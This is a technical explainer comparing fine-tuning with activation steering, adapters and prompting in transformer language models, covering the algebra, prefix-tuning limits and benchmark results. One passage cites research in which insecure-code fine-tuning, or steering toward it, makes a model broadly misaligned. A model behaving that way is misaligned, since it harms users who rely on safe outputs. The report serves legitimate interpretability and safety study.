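# When activation changes and prompts can stand in for fine-tuning a language model

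## What would it mean for a forward-pass change to replace a weight update?

A language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. These probabilities depend on two sets of numbers, the weights and the activations. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same whatever text goes in. The activations are intermediate results that the model computes afresh for each text, in a calculation called a forward pass.

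Fine-tuning trains a model further, usually on a smaller and more specific collection of examples, which changes its weights. A developer can also leave the weights alone and change what happens during the forward pass, either by adding numbers to the activations or by putting instructions and examples in the prompt. The results can look much the same. For example, a developer can make a model more polite by training it on polite replies, adding a "politeness" vector to its activations, or writing "be polite" at the top of the prompt. Whether these count as the same change depends on which similarities we require.

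Replacing a weight update with a forward-pass change would have practical benefits. Fine-tuning all of a model's weights usually takes about ten times as many processors as running the model, according to *LoRA Without Regret*, a set of experiments from the AI company Thinking Machines. An activation change is also easy to switch off, whereas fine-tuning is hard to undo, as Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Weights to Activations*. If an added vector did the same thing as training on harmful data, safety researchers could study the resulting behaviour without producing the trained model. That plan would fail if the model with the added vector matched the trained model only on the questions researchers had tested.

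### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words: x₁, x₂, …, xₙ. A lookup table E, the embedding, then turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds to tens of thousands of numbers depending on the size of the model:

hₜ = E(xₜ)

This vector is the start of the residual stream. Each of the model's layers (GPT-3, from 2020, has 96) adds something to the vector at every token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. At any depth, it is the sum of the original embedding and everything the layers have added so far.

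Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between tokens:

hₜ ← hₜ + Σⱼ aₜⱼ V hⱼ

The sum runs over token t and all the tokens before it. V is a matrix of weights, and aₜⱼ is how much token j contributes to the result for token t. The model computes aₜⱼ from the two tokens' vectors. Real models run many of these operations, called "attention heads", in parallel and add up the results.

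The second part is the MLP, short for multilayer perceptron, which works on each token separately:

hₜ ← hₜ + W₂ φ(W₁ hₜ)

Here φ is a simple nonlinear function, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. Without it, the two matrices would be equivalent to a single matrix. Most recent models use a gated variant with a third matrix, but the idea is the same. The "hₜ +" at the front of both formulas is the skip connection, which adds the old vector to the result of the calculation.

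After the last layer, a final matrix U, the unembedding, turns the vector into one score per possible token, and a function named softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

p(next token) = softmax(U hₜ)

These lines leave out a normalisation step that rescales the vector before each part uses it.

Because each layer adds its output to a running sum, a vector that an experimenter adds reaches later layers in the same way as one that an earlier layer produced. Attention also carries the effect of a change at one token to later tokens, but never to earlier ones.

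### Changing the weights

In ordinary fine-tuning, a training program shows the model examples, measures how far its predictions are from the desired ones, and shifts every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. After many repetitions a weight matrix W has become

W′ = W + ΔW

The term "parameter update" will cover any lasting change of this kind.

LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, freezes W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product gives the weight change, ΔW = BA, up to a scaling constant. If W is m × n, then B is m × r and A is r × n, where the rank r is small. LoRA therefore trains r(m + n) numbers for that matrix, compared with mn in full fine-tuning. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, that is 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million.

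This restriction makes LoRA learn less well than full fine-tuning on very large training sets. But Thinking Machines found that LoRA learned as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized sets of instructions and reasoning problems, and that even rank 1 was enough in reinforcement learning. Developers can also keep B and A in a separate file and unload them, which gives LoRA some of the convenience of the forward-pass methods. This report still counts LoRA as a parameter update because it alters weight matrices that the model already has.

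### Changing the forward pass

The simplest forward-pass intervention is a steering vector, a fixed vector v that someone adds to the residual stream at a chosen layer. The standard recipe, which *Kernelized Activation Steering* (2026) sets out compactly, starts from two sets of prompts. Set B shows the wanted behaviour and set A the unwanted one. The experimenter runs the model on both, records the activations at one layer, averages each set and subtracts:

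v = mean(activations on B) − mean(activations on A)

Whatever the two sets have in common, such as being in English, mostly cancels. Whatever separates them remains, including differences the experimenter didn't intend. If all the polite prompts happen to be longer, the vector will carry some "length" along with the politeness. At run time the intervention is

h ← h + αv

where the number α sets the strength. Layer and strength are usually a matter of trial and error on held-out examples. The recipe relies on the idea that models represent many concepts as directions in activation space. Ostermann and colleagues argue that this only needs to be roughly true for steering to work.

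A steering vector adds the same αv for every incoming activation h, whereas changing a weight matrix by ΔW changes its output by ΔW h, which depends on h. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows this limitation of steering vectors by writing the methods in one common form.

An activation adapter removes that limitation. It is a small trained function that looks at the activation and adds an amount that depends on it:

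h ← h + Q φ(P h)

P reduces the vector to a few numbers and Q expands them again; in the linear version, φ leaves its input unchanged. An adapter doesn't change the model's own weights, but it still requires training P and Q by gradient descent.

The last alternative is in-context learning, which works through the text of the prompt. Given "hot → cold, tall → short, fast →", a good model continues with "slow", although nobody trained it on that exercise. The examples change the vector at the final arrow, because attention lets it draw on the vectors of the earlier tokens. This effect lasts only while the examples are in the prompt.

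"Task vector" has two meanings. Ilharco and colleagues, who introduced the term in 2022, use it for the fine-tuned weights minus the base weights, a vector with one entry per weight. Hendel and colleagues, in 2023, use it for an activation. *Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning* (2025) describes the usual procedure for the second kind, which is to average the residual stream at the arrow tokens over many prompts like the one above, then add that average in a prompt with no examples. The model then does the task without them. The two meanings are easy to mix up. Ostermann and colleagues cite Ilharco's result, which is about adding weights, among their evidence that steering effects combine. From here on, this report calls the first a "weight task vector" and the second a "function vector", the name Todd and colleagues gave to a closely related discovery.

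### The activation displacement

To compare a weight change with an activation change, one needs to see what the weight change does to the activations. Write h(ℓ, t, x) for the base model's residual-stream vector after layer ℓ, at token t of input x, and h′(ℓ, t, x) for the fine-tuned model's vector at the same place. The activation displacement is the difference:

Δh(ℓ, t, x) = h′(ℓ, t, x) − h(ℓ, t, x)

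Both models have to process identical tokens. Otherwise the subtraction would mix the effect of training with the effect of different text.

Now add the displacement to the base model's activation. The result is h′, for any fine-tuned model whatever. Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, call this the oracle, and in an earlier blog post, Adila and Cooper, in *Activation Steering vs. Finetuning*, concede that it simply overwrites one model's state with the other's. Do this after the last layer and the base model gives exactly the fine-tuned model's probabilities, provided that fine-tuning left the unembedding alone. (Doing it at every layer takes some care. A correction at layer 5 already changes what layer 6 computes, so each new difference has to start from the corrected run, or part of the change counts twice.)

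So some activation change always reproduces the fine-tuned model, but that fact alone has no practical use. In a model with 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, the displacements for a single 100-token prompt come to about 13 million numbers. Each new prompt needs a new set, and the only way to obtain it is to run the fine-tuned model that the activation change was meant to replace. The useful question is whether one fixed, compact intervention can replace the weight update, including on inputs that weren't used to construct the intervention.

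The most compact candidate is the average displacement. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, computed it for a model they had fine-tuned to write insecure code. They were studying emergent misalignment, in which narrow training like this makes a model behave badly in general. They ran the base and fine-tuned models on 6,000 coding requests and averaged the displacement over the tokens of each request, then over requests, so that long requests counted no more than short ones. This gave one steering vector per layer.

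Averaging the activation changes across inputs discards how they vary from one input to another. Little is lost if fine-tuning shifts the activations in much the same direction on every input, but if it shifts them one way on code and the opposite way on recipes, the average could be close to zero even though the model has changed a great deal. Much depends on how training changed the model, particularly whether it stayed in the lazy regime, where the outputs remain close to a linear function of the weight change.

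The evidence is mixed. On the hopeful side, *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that the displacement on the first few tokens of random, unrelated text often reveals what the fine-tuning was about, and that steering with it can produce text typical of the fine-tuning data. So part of the displacement is present whatever the input text is about.

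*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) reports a less encouraging result about backtracking, where a model abandons a line of reasoning and tries another. The paper compares a steering vector for backtracking computed from a reasoning-tuned model's activations with one computed from its base model's. The two vectors pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.74, where 1 means the same direction). Either vector made the reasoning model backtrack, but neither had that effect on the base model. The direction existed before the reasoning training, which seems to have changed how later layers use it. Adding a vector can't make up for that change if the later layers don't respond to it.

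Adapters are an intermediate case. Adila and Cooper found that the displacements they measured lay close to a low-dimensional subspace, which suggests that a small adapter might work. But when they replaced the exact displacement with the best linear function of the activation, the output probabilities no longer matched the fine-tuned model's exactly. They were about as far off as those of ReFT, an existing adapter method, and often somewhat further.

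### Four standards for "the same"

Despite that last result, Adila and colleagues report that their own small adapters, all linear in this comparison, come within 0.2 to 0.9 percentage points of full fine-tuning on average across six benchmarks. These adapters learned the task directly instead of imitating a displacement. The results were also measured differently, the earlier one by comparing probabilities and this one by counting correct answers. It therefore helps to distinguish four standards.

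A pointwise match means the same output on one particular input, which the displacement achieves by construction. A task match means the same score on a test, though two models can both score 84% and get different questions wrong. A generalisation match means the same behaviour on kinds of input that weren't used for training or for building the substitute. An internal match means that the two models arrive at their outputs by the same computation, which even identical outputs on every possible input would not guarantee.

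McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, give a clear example of models that match on a task but generalise differently. They fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, an early transformer, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the order of the training examples and in the starting weights of the small classifier on top. On ordinary test questions, all 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and any two agreed on about 93% of the answers. On sentence pairs with subject and object swapped, their scores ranged from 0% to 66%. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", but a model that only checks for shared words will judge that it does.

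If one of those copies were the fine-tuned model and another the proposed substitute, the standard test would show no difference between them. The experiment also shows that two runs of the same fine-tuning can generalise differently, so a steering vector shouldn't have to reproduce one run exactly. A better test is whether the substitute differs more from a fine-tuned model than a second fine-tuning run does.

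The choice of training method matters too, because even two parameter updates can match on a task and have little else in common. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) compared models that the two methods had trained to equal accuracy. The LoRA weight matrices contained strong new directions unlike any in the original matrices, while full fine-tuning produced almost none of these. The fully fine-tuned models had also forgotten more of their original training.

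Even when outputs agree, an internal mismatch can show up once the model is trained further. Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, trained 278 small transformers on statements about the positions of cities. The models differed only in their random seed and reached nearly the same training loss. Yang and Park then fine-tuned each one to compute angles between cities within the same half of the world. The median model got 89% right on new questions of that kind, but accuracy on questions that mixed the two halves ranged from 7% to 50% across models.

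Next they tried to repair two of the poor generalisers before fine-tuning, using one of the best models as a teacher. Training a poor model to imitate the teacher's outputs raised the agreement between their top predictions from 81% to 83 or 84%, but the model still scored about 7% on the mixed questions after fine-tuning. Training it to imitate the teacher's activations at the fifth layer, and continuing to do so during fine-tuning, raised the scores to 27% and 28%. The teacher scored at least 40%. Most of the work is on a toy world, but copying activations also beat a control in two small language models.

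## Which weight changes can an activation change reproduce exactly?

Some weight changes can be rewritten exactly as activation changes by regrouping the terms in the arithmetic. The two resulting models then agree on every input, so their equivalence doesn't need to be tested. But each of these cases requires a condition that ordinary fine-tuning often fails to meet.

### Constant vectors

A linear layer multiplies its input h by a matrix W and adds a fixed vector b, the bias. Adding a steering vector v to the result gives

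Wh + b + v = Wh + (b + v)

so a steering vector is a change of bias, which is also how Xu and colleagues classify it. The same goes for a vector added to the residual stream after a layer, which could equally have come from a bias in the MLP's output. Many current models have no biases at all, in which case v acts as one that the designers left out.

Adding a vector v to the activations is equivalent to changing a bias only if v is added at every token. Experimenters sometimes add a vector only at the last token, or only while the model writes its reply. A bias change can't reproduce this, because a bias adds the same vector at every token.

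Fine-tuning mostly changes matrices, however, and a constant vector can match ΔW h exactly only on inputs that all give it the same value. How far off the vector is elsewhere depends on the inputs as much as on the weight change. Take inputs with two coordinates, and a weight change that copies coordinate 1 into coordinate 2:

ΔW h = (0, h₁)

Suppose three inputs have first coordinates 1, 2 and −1. The weight change adds 1, 2 and −1 to their second coordinates. The constant with the smallest total squared error is the average of these changes, 2/3, which leaves errors of 1/3, 4/3 and −5/3. The squared errors add up to 14/3, while the squares of the original changes add up to 6, so about 78% of the squared change remains unexplained.

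Now suppose the first coordinates are 9, 10 and 11. The best constant adds 10 and leaves errors of −1, 0 and 1. The squared errors sum to 2, which is less than 1% of 302, the sum of the squared coordinates.

The weight change is identical in the two cases. The constant does well in the second because the inputs share a large common component and differ little around it. In general the best constant vector is ΔW times the average input, and the share it leaves unexplained is

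variance / (variance + mean²)

where both terms refer to the amount that the weight change adds. Prompts with the same format and topic may well look like the second case, at least in some layers.

But a constant that fits well on such inputs may fit poorly on others. If the first coordinate in the second model is −10, the weight change subtracts 10 while the constant still adds 10, so the result is off by 20, compared with 10 if no constant were added.

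### Changes that depend on the input

The copying example is a LoRA update of rank one. At that rank B is a single column u and A a single row wᵀ, so

ΔW h = u (wᵀh)

The rank-1 update uwᵀ adds (wᵀh)u to the layer's output, so the change always lies along u, but its size and sign can vary with the input h. Adila and colleagues describe an activation update as a rank-1 LoRA restricted to a single direction. A fixed steering vector can reproduce the weight update exactly only if wᵀh is the same for every input.

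Linear activation adapters come closer to LoRA. Write one as I + A, where I leaves the vector as it is and A = QP (not LoRA's A). Placed directly after W, it gives

(I + A)(Wh) = ((I + A)W) h

Adding a low-rank linear adapter to a linear layer's output h, so that h becomes h + Ah with A = QP, is the same as replacing the layer's weights W by (I + A)W and any bias b by (I + A)b. The weights change by AW = Q(PW), a product of two thin matrices, which is exactly a LoRA update.

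An adapter after W cannot always reproduce a change to W's weights, because it can only recombine what W has already computed. If W's output depends on the first coordinate of its input but not the second, the adapter can rescale the first but cannot recover the second, whereas a weight change can make the output depend on both. In a typical MLP, the hidden vector is about four times as wide as the output, so W₂ discards at least three quarters of the directions in it, and no later adapter can recover them. If W is square and invertible, no information is lost, and the adapter A = ΔW W⁻¹ reproduces any weight change ΔW.

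Removing a direction is a special case. Let r be a vector of length 1. To remove r from a layer's output y, subtract the part of y that lies along it:

y − r(rᵀy) = (I − rrᵀ) y

Removing the component along a unit vector r from the output of W is an adapter with A = −rrᵀ, so it equals replacing W by (I − rrᵀ)W. If r points along the first coordinate, the new matrix is W with its first row set to zero. Applying the same projection to the embedding and to every matrix and bias that writes to the residual stream keeps the stream's component along r at zero, exactly as removing it after each step would.

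### The skip connection

Most adapters don't sit directly after a matrix. They act on the whole residual stream, which also contains whatever the skip connection carried past the layer. Adila and colleagues work out what follows from this in their Proposition 4.1. They write one layer as

g(x) = x + W₂F(x)

where F(x) is the MLP's hidden vector after the nonlinearity, and they hold F fixed. Tuning the output weights W₂ changes the second term and leaves x as it was, since no weight multiplies the skip connection. An adapter after the block gives (I + A)(x + W₂F(x)), which applies one and the same matrix to both terms.

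Their example takes place in a plane, with x and F(x) both confined to the horizontal axis and F(x) = ReLU(x), the function that turns negative numbers into zero. The base model outputs x + ReLU(x) on that axis and zero on the other. Tuning W₂ can produce

(x + α₁ReLU(x), α₂ReLU(x))

and steering can produce

(β₁(x + ReLU(x)), β₂(x + ReLU(x)))

Suppose fine-tuning doubles the MLP's contribution, so that the first coordinate becomes x + 2ReLU(x). An input of −2 still gives −2, and an input of 2 gives 6. Steering can keep the first output at −2 only if β₁ is 1, but then an input of 2 gives 4 instead of 6. No linear adapter after the block can reproduce even this simple weight change. If fine-tuning instead doubles the skip connection, giving 2x + ReLU(x), neither method can reproduce the change.

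Using both methods at once solves it, by halving the MLP's output weight and then doubling everything. More generally, a layer can then compute Mx + NF(x) for any N and any invertible M, by setting I + A = M and changing W₂ by M⁻¹N − W₂. The proof in the paper's appendix has M − I in place of M in the formula for the change to W₂, but this slip doesn't affect the conclusion.

The proposition is limited in scope because, in a space with thousands of dimensions, the skip connection and the MLP output may point in different directions, which lets an adapter separate them. Adila and colleagues prove that if the two occupy subspaces that share only the zero vector, an adapter after the block can reproduce any linear adapter on the MLP output alone. They add that this condition is strong and fails when either part fills the whole space, as is usual. Even when the two can be separated, doing so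 may require matrices with very large entries.

A weight change spread over all the remaining layers can also reproduce the effect of an adapter at one point in the forward pass when a change to W₂ cannot. If I + A has an inverse, one can multiply every later matrix that reads from the stream by I + A, and every later matrix that writes to it by the inverse. Without normalisation, the outputs are then exactly those of the steered model, but normalisation generally breaks this match.

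The gap between the methods hardly shows in test scores. Adila and colleagues trained LoRA and an adapter together, with their outputs constrained to separate directions, on nine pairs of model and benchmark. The joint method scored highest in three, by 0.6 percentage points or less, tied for best in two and scored below another method in four. They also find that, for small changes, the methods are much closer to each other than the exact algebra suggests.

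### What a prefix does to attention

Prompts act on the forward pass through attention. For a single query token, a small weight change (the token-patch) can reproduce the prompt's effect on a block's output. Finding a prompt that matches a given weight change is harder.

In *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) studied prefix-tuning, the most powerful kind of prompt. An ordinary or "hard" prompt consists of real tokens. A soft prompt replaces their embeddings with vectors that gradient descent can adjust freely. Prefix-tuning places such trained vectors in front of the input at every layer. Every hard prompt is a possible soft prompt, and every soft prompt is a possible prefix, so anything a prefix can't do, a hard or soft prompt can't do either.

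Recall that attention gives token t a weighted sum of the vectors V hⱼ, with weights aₜⱼ that add up to 1. A prefix vector p takes some share s of that total. All the other weights shrink by the same factor, from aₜⱼ to (1 − s)aₜⱼ, and the output becomes

(1 − s) × (old output) + s × Vp

If a token's attention to three earlier words was 60%, 30% and 10%, and the prefix takes half, the words get 30%, 15% and 5%, so their ratios stay the same. The prefix can only pull the output towards the fixed vector Vp. This is a little more flexible than a steering vector, because the prefix's share of attention, s, depends on the token. A longer prefix provides several such vectors to mix. But fine-tuning can change the matrices that determine attention, and so give the 10% word the most attention.

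Petrov and colleagues trained a transformer with one layer and one attention head to sort ten digits in ascending order, which it did with 91% accuracy. For descending order, full fine-tuning reached 85% accuracy, while a one-vector prefix reached 0%. The original model attended to the smallest digits first, and the prefix could not reverse that order.

Prefixes did much better at bringing out skills the model already had. Another small model had learned four tasks in equal proportions: sorting in ascending order, sorting in descending order, adding one to each digit and adding two to each digit. Without a prefix, it picked among them at random. With the right prefix, it did the chosen task 90% to 98% of the time. In a deeper model, a prefix got the model to combine two skills it already had, sorting and then adding one, with 93% accuracy.

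Prefix-tuning failed on a task that needed a new skill, replacing each number in a list with how often it occurs there (3, 0, 0, 1 becomes 1, 2, 2, 1). A shortage of trainable parameters doesn't explain the failure, because a rank-1 LoRA update with exactly as many parameters as the prefix reached 92% accuracy on this task in a four-layer model, while the prefix stayed at 0%.

These are toy models, and the algebra is exact only for a layer whose other inputs stay the same. In a deep model, the prefix changes the next layer's inputs and therefore its attention pattern. Petrov and colleagues calculated this effect for two attention layers with nothing between them. Apart from scaling factors, each term the prefix adds to the attention score between two tokens depends on only one of them. Fine-tuning can also change how the score depends on both tokens together.

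*PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) disputes the view that prefixes leave attention patterns unchanged. In its experiments, prefixes shifted the attention patterns of language models substantially, and longer prefixes shifted them more. It also describes the added vectors as dependent on the query token. The two accounts are compatible, because different tokens can mix several prefix vectors in different proportions, and the added direction is strictly fixed only for a prefix of length one. In the trained prefixes that Petrov and colleagues inspected, however, the mixture barely varied from input to input.

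### When prompts are universal

A fixed transformer is a universal approximator by prompting if, for every function in some broad class and every margin of error, there is a prompt that brings the transformer's output within that margin of the function's output. Several papers prove results of this kind. These results mostly don't conflict with the finding that a prefix can't make a model sort in descending order, because the proofs are about different transformers.

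*Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) constructs a transformer that soft prompts can steer to approximate a wide class of functions on sequences. It also shows that, for a one-layer transformer with given weights, prompt tuning can't fit certain datasets in which two examples share a token. Petrov (2025), in the doctoral thesis *Universal In-context Approximation*, objects that the construction in effect memorises all possible functions beforehand and needs a deeper model to reach a smaller error.

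*Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2024) shows that a single attention head with a suitable prefix can approximate any continuous function on a sphere. Each prefix vector stores a point on the sphere and the function's value there. The head compares the input with all the stored points and averages their values, giving nearby points the most weight, so the prefix works like a smoothed lookup table. For functions on sequences of T tokens, T + 2 layers are enough.

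This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because the input tokens attend to the table and never need to attend differently to each other. But the proof relies on hand-built weights, which Petrov concedes are unlikely to arise from training on real data. The table can also be extremely long. The proof covers spheres of dimension m ≥ 8, and its bound on the length grows as the error to the power −(10 + 14m + 4m²). At m = 8, halving the error multiplies the bound by 2³⁷⁸, a number with 114 digits, though a tighter bound may exist.

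Two more results depend on specially designed models. *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (2025) uses short prompts to approximate continuous functions, with an eight-layer transformer that has an unusual activation function in its first layer. *Ask, and it shall be given* (2025) proves that there is a single finite transformer that can compute any computable function given the right prompt, roughly as one computer can run any program. The proof doesn't show that a language model trained on web text can do this.

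Hsu and Lai (2026) give the strongest answer to the objection about hand-built weights in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*. Their network has a single attention layer with random, untrained weights. They also encode samples of the target function in a soft prompt, and they find each prompt vector by solving a system of linear equations, which almost surely has a solution when the weights are random. Their method also needs a far shorter prompt. For the smoothest functions they consider on a two-dimensional domain, the error bound falls roughly as one over the square root of the prompt length.

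Their assumptions are still very different from how a chatbot works. The question is a single token, the answer is a single number, and the prompt vectors can take values that no real token has and grow larger as the prompt gets longer. The prompt also has to contain the function, sample by sample, so anyone who could write it would already know the answers to many questions.

Restricting prompts to real tokens limits what they can make a model do. With a vocabulary of 100 tokens, there are 100 one-token prompts but 100¹⁰⁰ ways to assign a one-token answer to each one-token question. Petrov, Torr and Bibi showed in 2023 that one soft vector can select any of these assignments in a suitably built transformer. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, prove that for some sets of questions, no transformer has real-token prompts for every possible set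 of answers if prompt length may grow only polynomially with answer length. The theorem places no limit on answer length. If answer length is limited and the transformer is designed around the questions, suitable prompts do exist.

Yu and colleagues also find that a prompt much shorter than the answer has little effect on the answer's later parts. A prompt that is far too long leaves the question with little influence, for much the same reason that a prefix scales down attention to everything else. If such a prompt produces the right answer to one question, it produces nearly the same answer to any other question with the same length and last token. The theorem doesn't give a figure for how long is too long in an actual model. Even where a good prompt exists, finding the best one is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently in every case.

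*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) reports a small test on a network trained to predict coin flips, where each sequence came from a coin with a bias drawn uniformly at random. The new task had only two possible coins. Soft prompts improved the predictions but couldn't make them optimal. If we treat the prompt as a run of earlier flips, it can narrow the likely biases to around one value, but it can't leave exactly two values possible. Fine-tuning the weights adapted the network more flexibly, because it could change how the network updates its predictions after each flip.

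## How closely do small activation changes track small weight changes?

Few weight changes have an exact counterpart among activation changes, but a small activation change may still closely approximate the effect of a small weight change. A smooth function responds almost linearly to a small change, so one can compare a layer's linear responses to the two kinds of change. Adila and colleagues do this for the MLP.

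### Two expansions of one layer

With its third matrix, the gated MLP computes

y = W₂(φ(W₁h) ⊙ W₃h)

The symbol ⊙ stands for multiplying two vectors entry by entry. Write g = W₁h for the gate, u = W₃h for the value and m = φ(g) ⊙ u for the hidden vector, so that y = W₂m. W₂ is the down-projection, which brings the long hidden vector back to the width of the residual stream. By the product rule, small changes to the gate and the value change the hidden vector by

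Δm ≈ φ′(g) ⊙ u ⊙ Δg + φ(g) ⊙ Δu

Steering just before the MLP replaces h with h + Δh. The gate then changes by W₁Δh and the value by W₃Δh, which gives

Δy ≈ W₂[φ′(g) ⊙ u ⊙ W₁Δh + φ(g) ⊙ W₃Δh]

Fine-tuning leaves h alone and changes the three matrices, which gives

Δy ≈ W₂[φ′(g) ⊙ u ⊙ ΔW₁h + φ(g) ⊙ ΔW₃h] + ΔW₂m

The gate and value terms have the same form in both formulas, with W₁Δh replacing ΔW₁h and W₃Δh replacing ΔW₃h. In an MLP one number wide, with all three weights equal to 1 and φ = ReLU, h = 2 gives an output of 2 × 2 = 4. Adding 0.1 to h gives 2.1 × 2.1 = 4.41, which the linear formula approximates as 4.4. Raising W₁ and W₃ by 5% has the same effect, because it also turns both factors into 2.1. But for h = 4, the same weight change turns both factors into 4.2, so the matching activation change is 0.2. A fixed vector can't match the weight change at both inputs, but an adapter that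 adds 0.05h can.

The down-projection term, ΔW₂m, has no counterpart in the steering formula, because Δh is added before the MLP and still passes through the original W₂. For example, if W₂ is zero, the MLP outputs zero for every Δh, but fine-tuning W₂ can make the output nonzero.

The obstacle is usually weaker than this. Adila and Cooper argue that steering before the MLP can't produce any part of ΔW₂m that lies outside the span of W₂'s columns. But W₂ normally has several times more columns than rows, so its columns will usually span the whole space. For a single token, we can then often find a Δh that produces the missing term. Each token needs its own Δh, though, and there is no reason to expect a fixed vector or small linear adapter to provide them all.

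### Steering after the block

A vector added to the MLP's output avoids this problem because it doesn't pass through W₂. Adila and colleagues steer after the whole block, once the MLP's output has been added to what the skip connection carries. This makes no difference for a fixed vector, but it matters for an adapter, because what an adapter adds depends on the activation it receives. An adapter on the MLP's output can use only that output, while one after the block can also use the result of the attention layer and everything from earlier blocks. If W₂ is zero, an adapter on the MLP's output receives zero for every token, so it can only add the same vector to every token.

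To support this choice, Adila and colleagues measured activations in a small Llama model on Winogrande, a fill-in-the-blank test. The MLP's output was 40% to 70% as large as the block's, and they infer that steering the MLP's output covers at most 70% of the change from fine-tuning. But they measured the size of the activations, not how much fine-tuning changed them, and fine-tuning could change the smaller component more than the larger one.

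Steering after the block could also lose something, since it mixes two signals that an adapter on the MLP's output would keep apart. Theorem 3.1 gives the size of this loss for linear adapters. Take a set of tokens, let the columns of X be their MLP outputs, and let the columns of Y be the vectors that the skip connection carries past the MLP. An adapter Aₚ on the MLP's output adds AₚX. The best linear adapter A after the block can imitate this with a relative squared error of

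min over A of ‖A(X + Y) − AₚX‖² / ‖AₚX‖² = Σᵢ (σᵢ² / Σⱼ σⱼ²) sin²θᵢ

The singular value decomposition splits AₚX into patterns of variation across the tokens. The singular value σᵢ measures the strength of pattern i, and θᵢ is the angle between that pattern and the space of patterns that linear functions of X + Y can produce. An adapter after the block can copy the part of a change that varies across tokens like some linear combination of the block's outputs, and the error is the part it can't copy.

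In the ReLU example from the discussion of skip connections, inputs −2 and 2 give Y = (−2, 2) and X = (0, 2), which sum to (−2, 4). An adapter that doubles the MLP's output adds (0, 2). The multiple of the sum closest to this change is (−0.8, 1.6), which leaves 20% of the squared change unmatched.

Adila and colleagues remark that the error is small when the skip connection's contribution is relatively small. They measure the MLP's output as at most 70% as large as the block's, so the skip connection's contribution must be at least 30% as large, which isn't small. The error can also be zero simply because there are fewer tokens than dimensions. A linear adapter then usually has enough free parameters to fit any pattern on those tokens, so zero error doesn't show that it will fit the next one. The theorem compares one adapter with another, so it doesn't bound the distance between an adapter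 and a fine-tuned model.

### What trained adapters achieve

In their main experiment, Adila and colleagues put a linear adapter of rank 8 after every block and trained these adapters directly on a task. They did this with four models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on six tasks: yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ), Winogrande, school science questions (ARC-Challenge), two sets of math word problems (GSM8K and AQuA), and evaluating long nested expressions (ListOps). They chose the learning rate on validation data and averaged five runs, but ran full fine-tuning only once.

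The adapters had at most 0.04% as many trainable parameters as the model. The average gap to full fine-tuning mentioned earlier was 0.2 percentage points for Llama-3.2-1B, 0.7 for Gemma-3-1B and 0.9 for Qwen3-4B. Some gaps on individual tasks were larger. With Llama, for instance, the adapters scored 2.0 points lower than full fine-tuning on BoolQ and 1.9 higher on Winogrande. LoRA, with about ten times as many trainable parameters, did worse than the adapters on the two smallest models but better on Qwen, where it beat full fine-tuning by 0.8 points.

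ReFT (representation fine-tuning), which Wu and colleagues introduced in 2024, did much worse. It is also a low-rank linear adapter, but the directions it edits must be perpendicular and of length 1. Adila and Cooper describe it as an edit of the MLP's output, equivalent to a low-rank change in W₂ plus a constant. With the same number of trainable parameters, and also applied at every layer, ReFT averaged 2.8 to 10.9 points below full fine-tuning, depending on the model. On ListOps it fell short by 16.9 points with Llama-3.2-1B and 15.5 with Gemma, compared with 0.8 and 0.6 for the new adapters.

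The new location may not explain the improvement, because more than the location differed. Adila and colleagues tuned whether ReFT edited only the last token of the prompt or its first seven and last seven tokens. Their own adapters are in every block and appear to act on every token. Editing fourteen tokens may be too little for a long nested expression. One passage in the paper also describes ReFT as acting on the residual stream, in which case the location would hardly differ.

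Replacing each adapter with a single trained vector per layer reduces accuracy further, though perhaps less than one would expect. For the smallest Llama model, this means training about 33,000 numbers. The vectors averaged 1.7 to 4.7 points below full fine-tuning, depending on the model. Across the four models, the average loss was largest on ListOps (about 4.5 points) and AQuA (3.9), and smallest on Winogrande (1.1). The largest single losses were 11.8 points on ListOps with Qwen and 9.1 on BoolQ with Gemma.

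The same experiment included LoFiT, which steers at the attention heads and therefore before the MLP. It did much worse than the single vectors on both Llama models but slightly better on Gemma and Qwen. Steering before the MLP therefore does not always have the disadvantage that the algebra suggests.

Two further experiments used less clear-cut objectives. In one, on instruction tuning, Adila and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on about 52,000 instructions with replies, then measured how often a judge preferred its answers to GPT-4 Turbo's, correcting for length. Full fine-tuning won 11.5% of the time, a nonlinear adapter 11.3%, a linear adapter 11.0% and the better of two LoRA versions 10.5%. ReFT, applied at every layer with as many parameters as the adapters, scored within 0.04 points of the linear adapter. All these figures have standard errors of around half a point, so the differences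 are too small to rank the methods.

Reinforcement learning on GSM8K raised a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model's accuracy from 10.2% to 84.3% with linear adapters, 84.7% with nonlinear adapters and 81.5% with LoRA. The experiment did not include full fine-tuning. The model had already learned from DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model, and its answers were limited to about 1,000 tokens, so part of the gain may come from learning to finish within that limit.

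All of these adapters were trained on the task itself and, apart from the judge's preferences, were measured by accuracy. So the experiments show that adapters can match fine-tuning's performance on a task, but not that they learn the same function.

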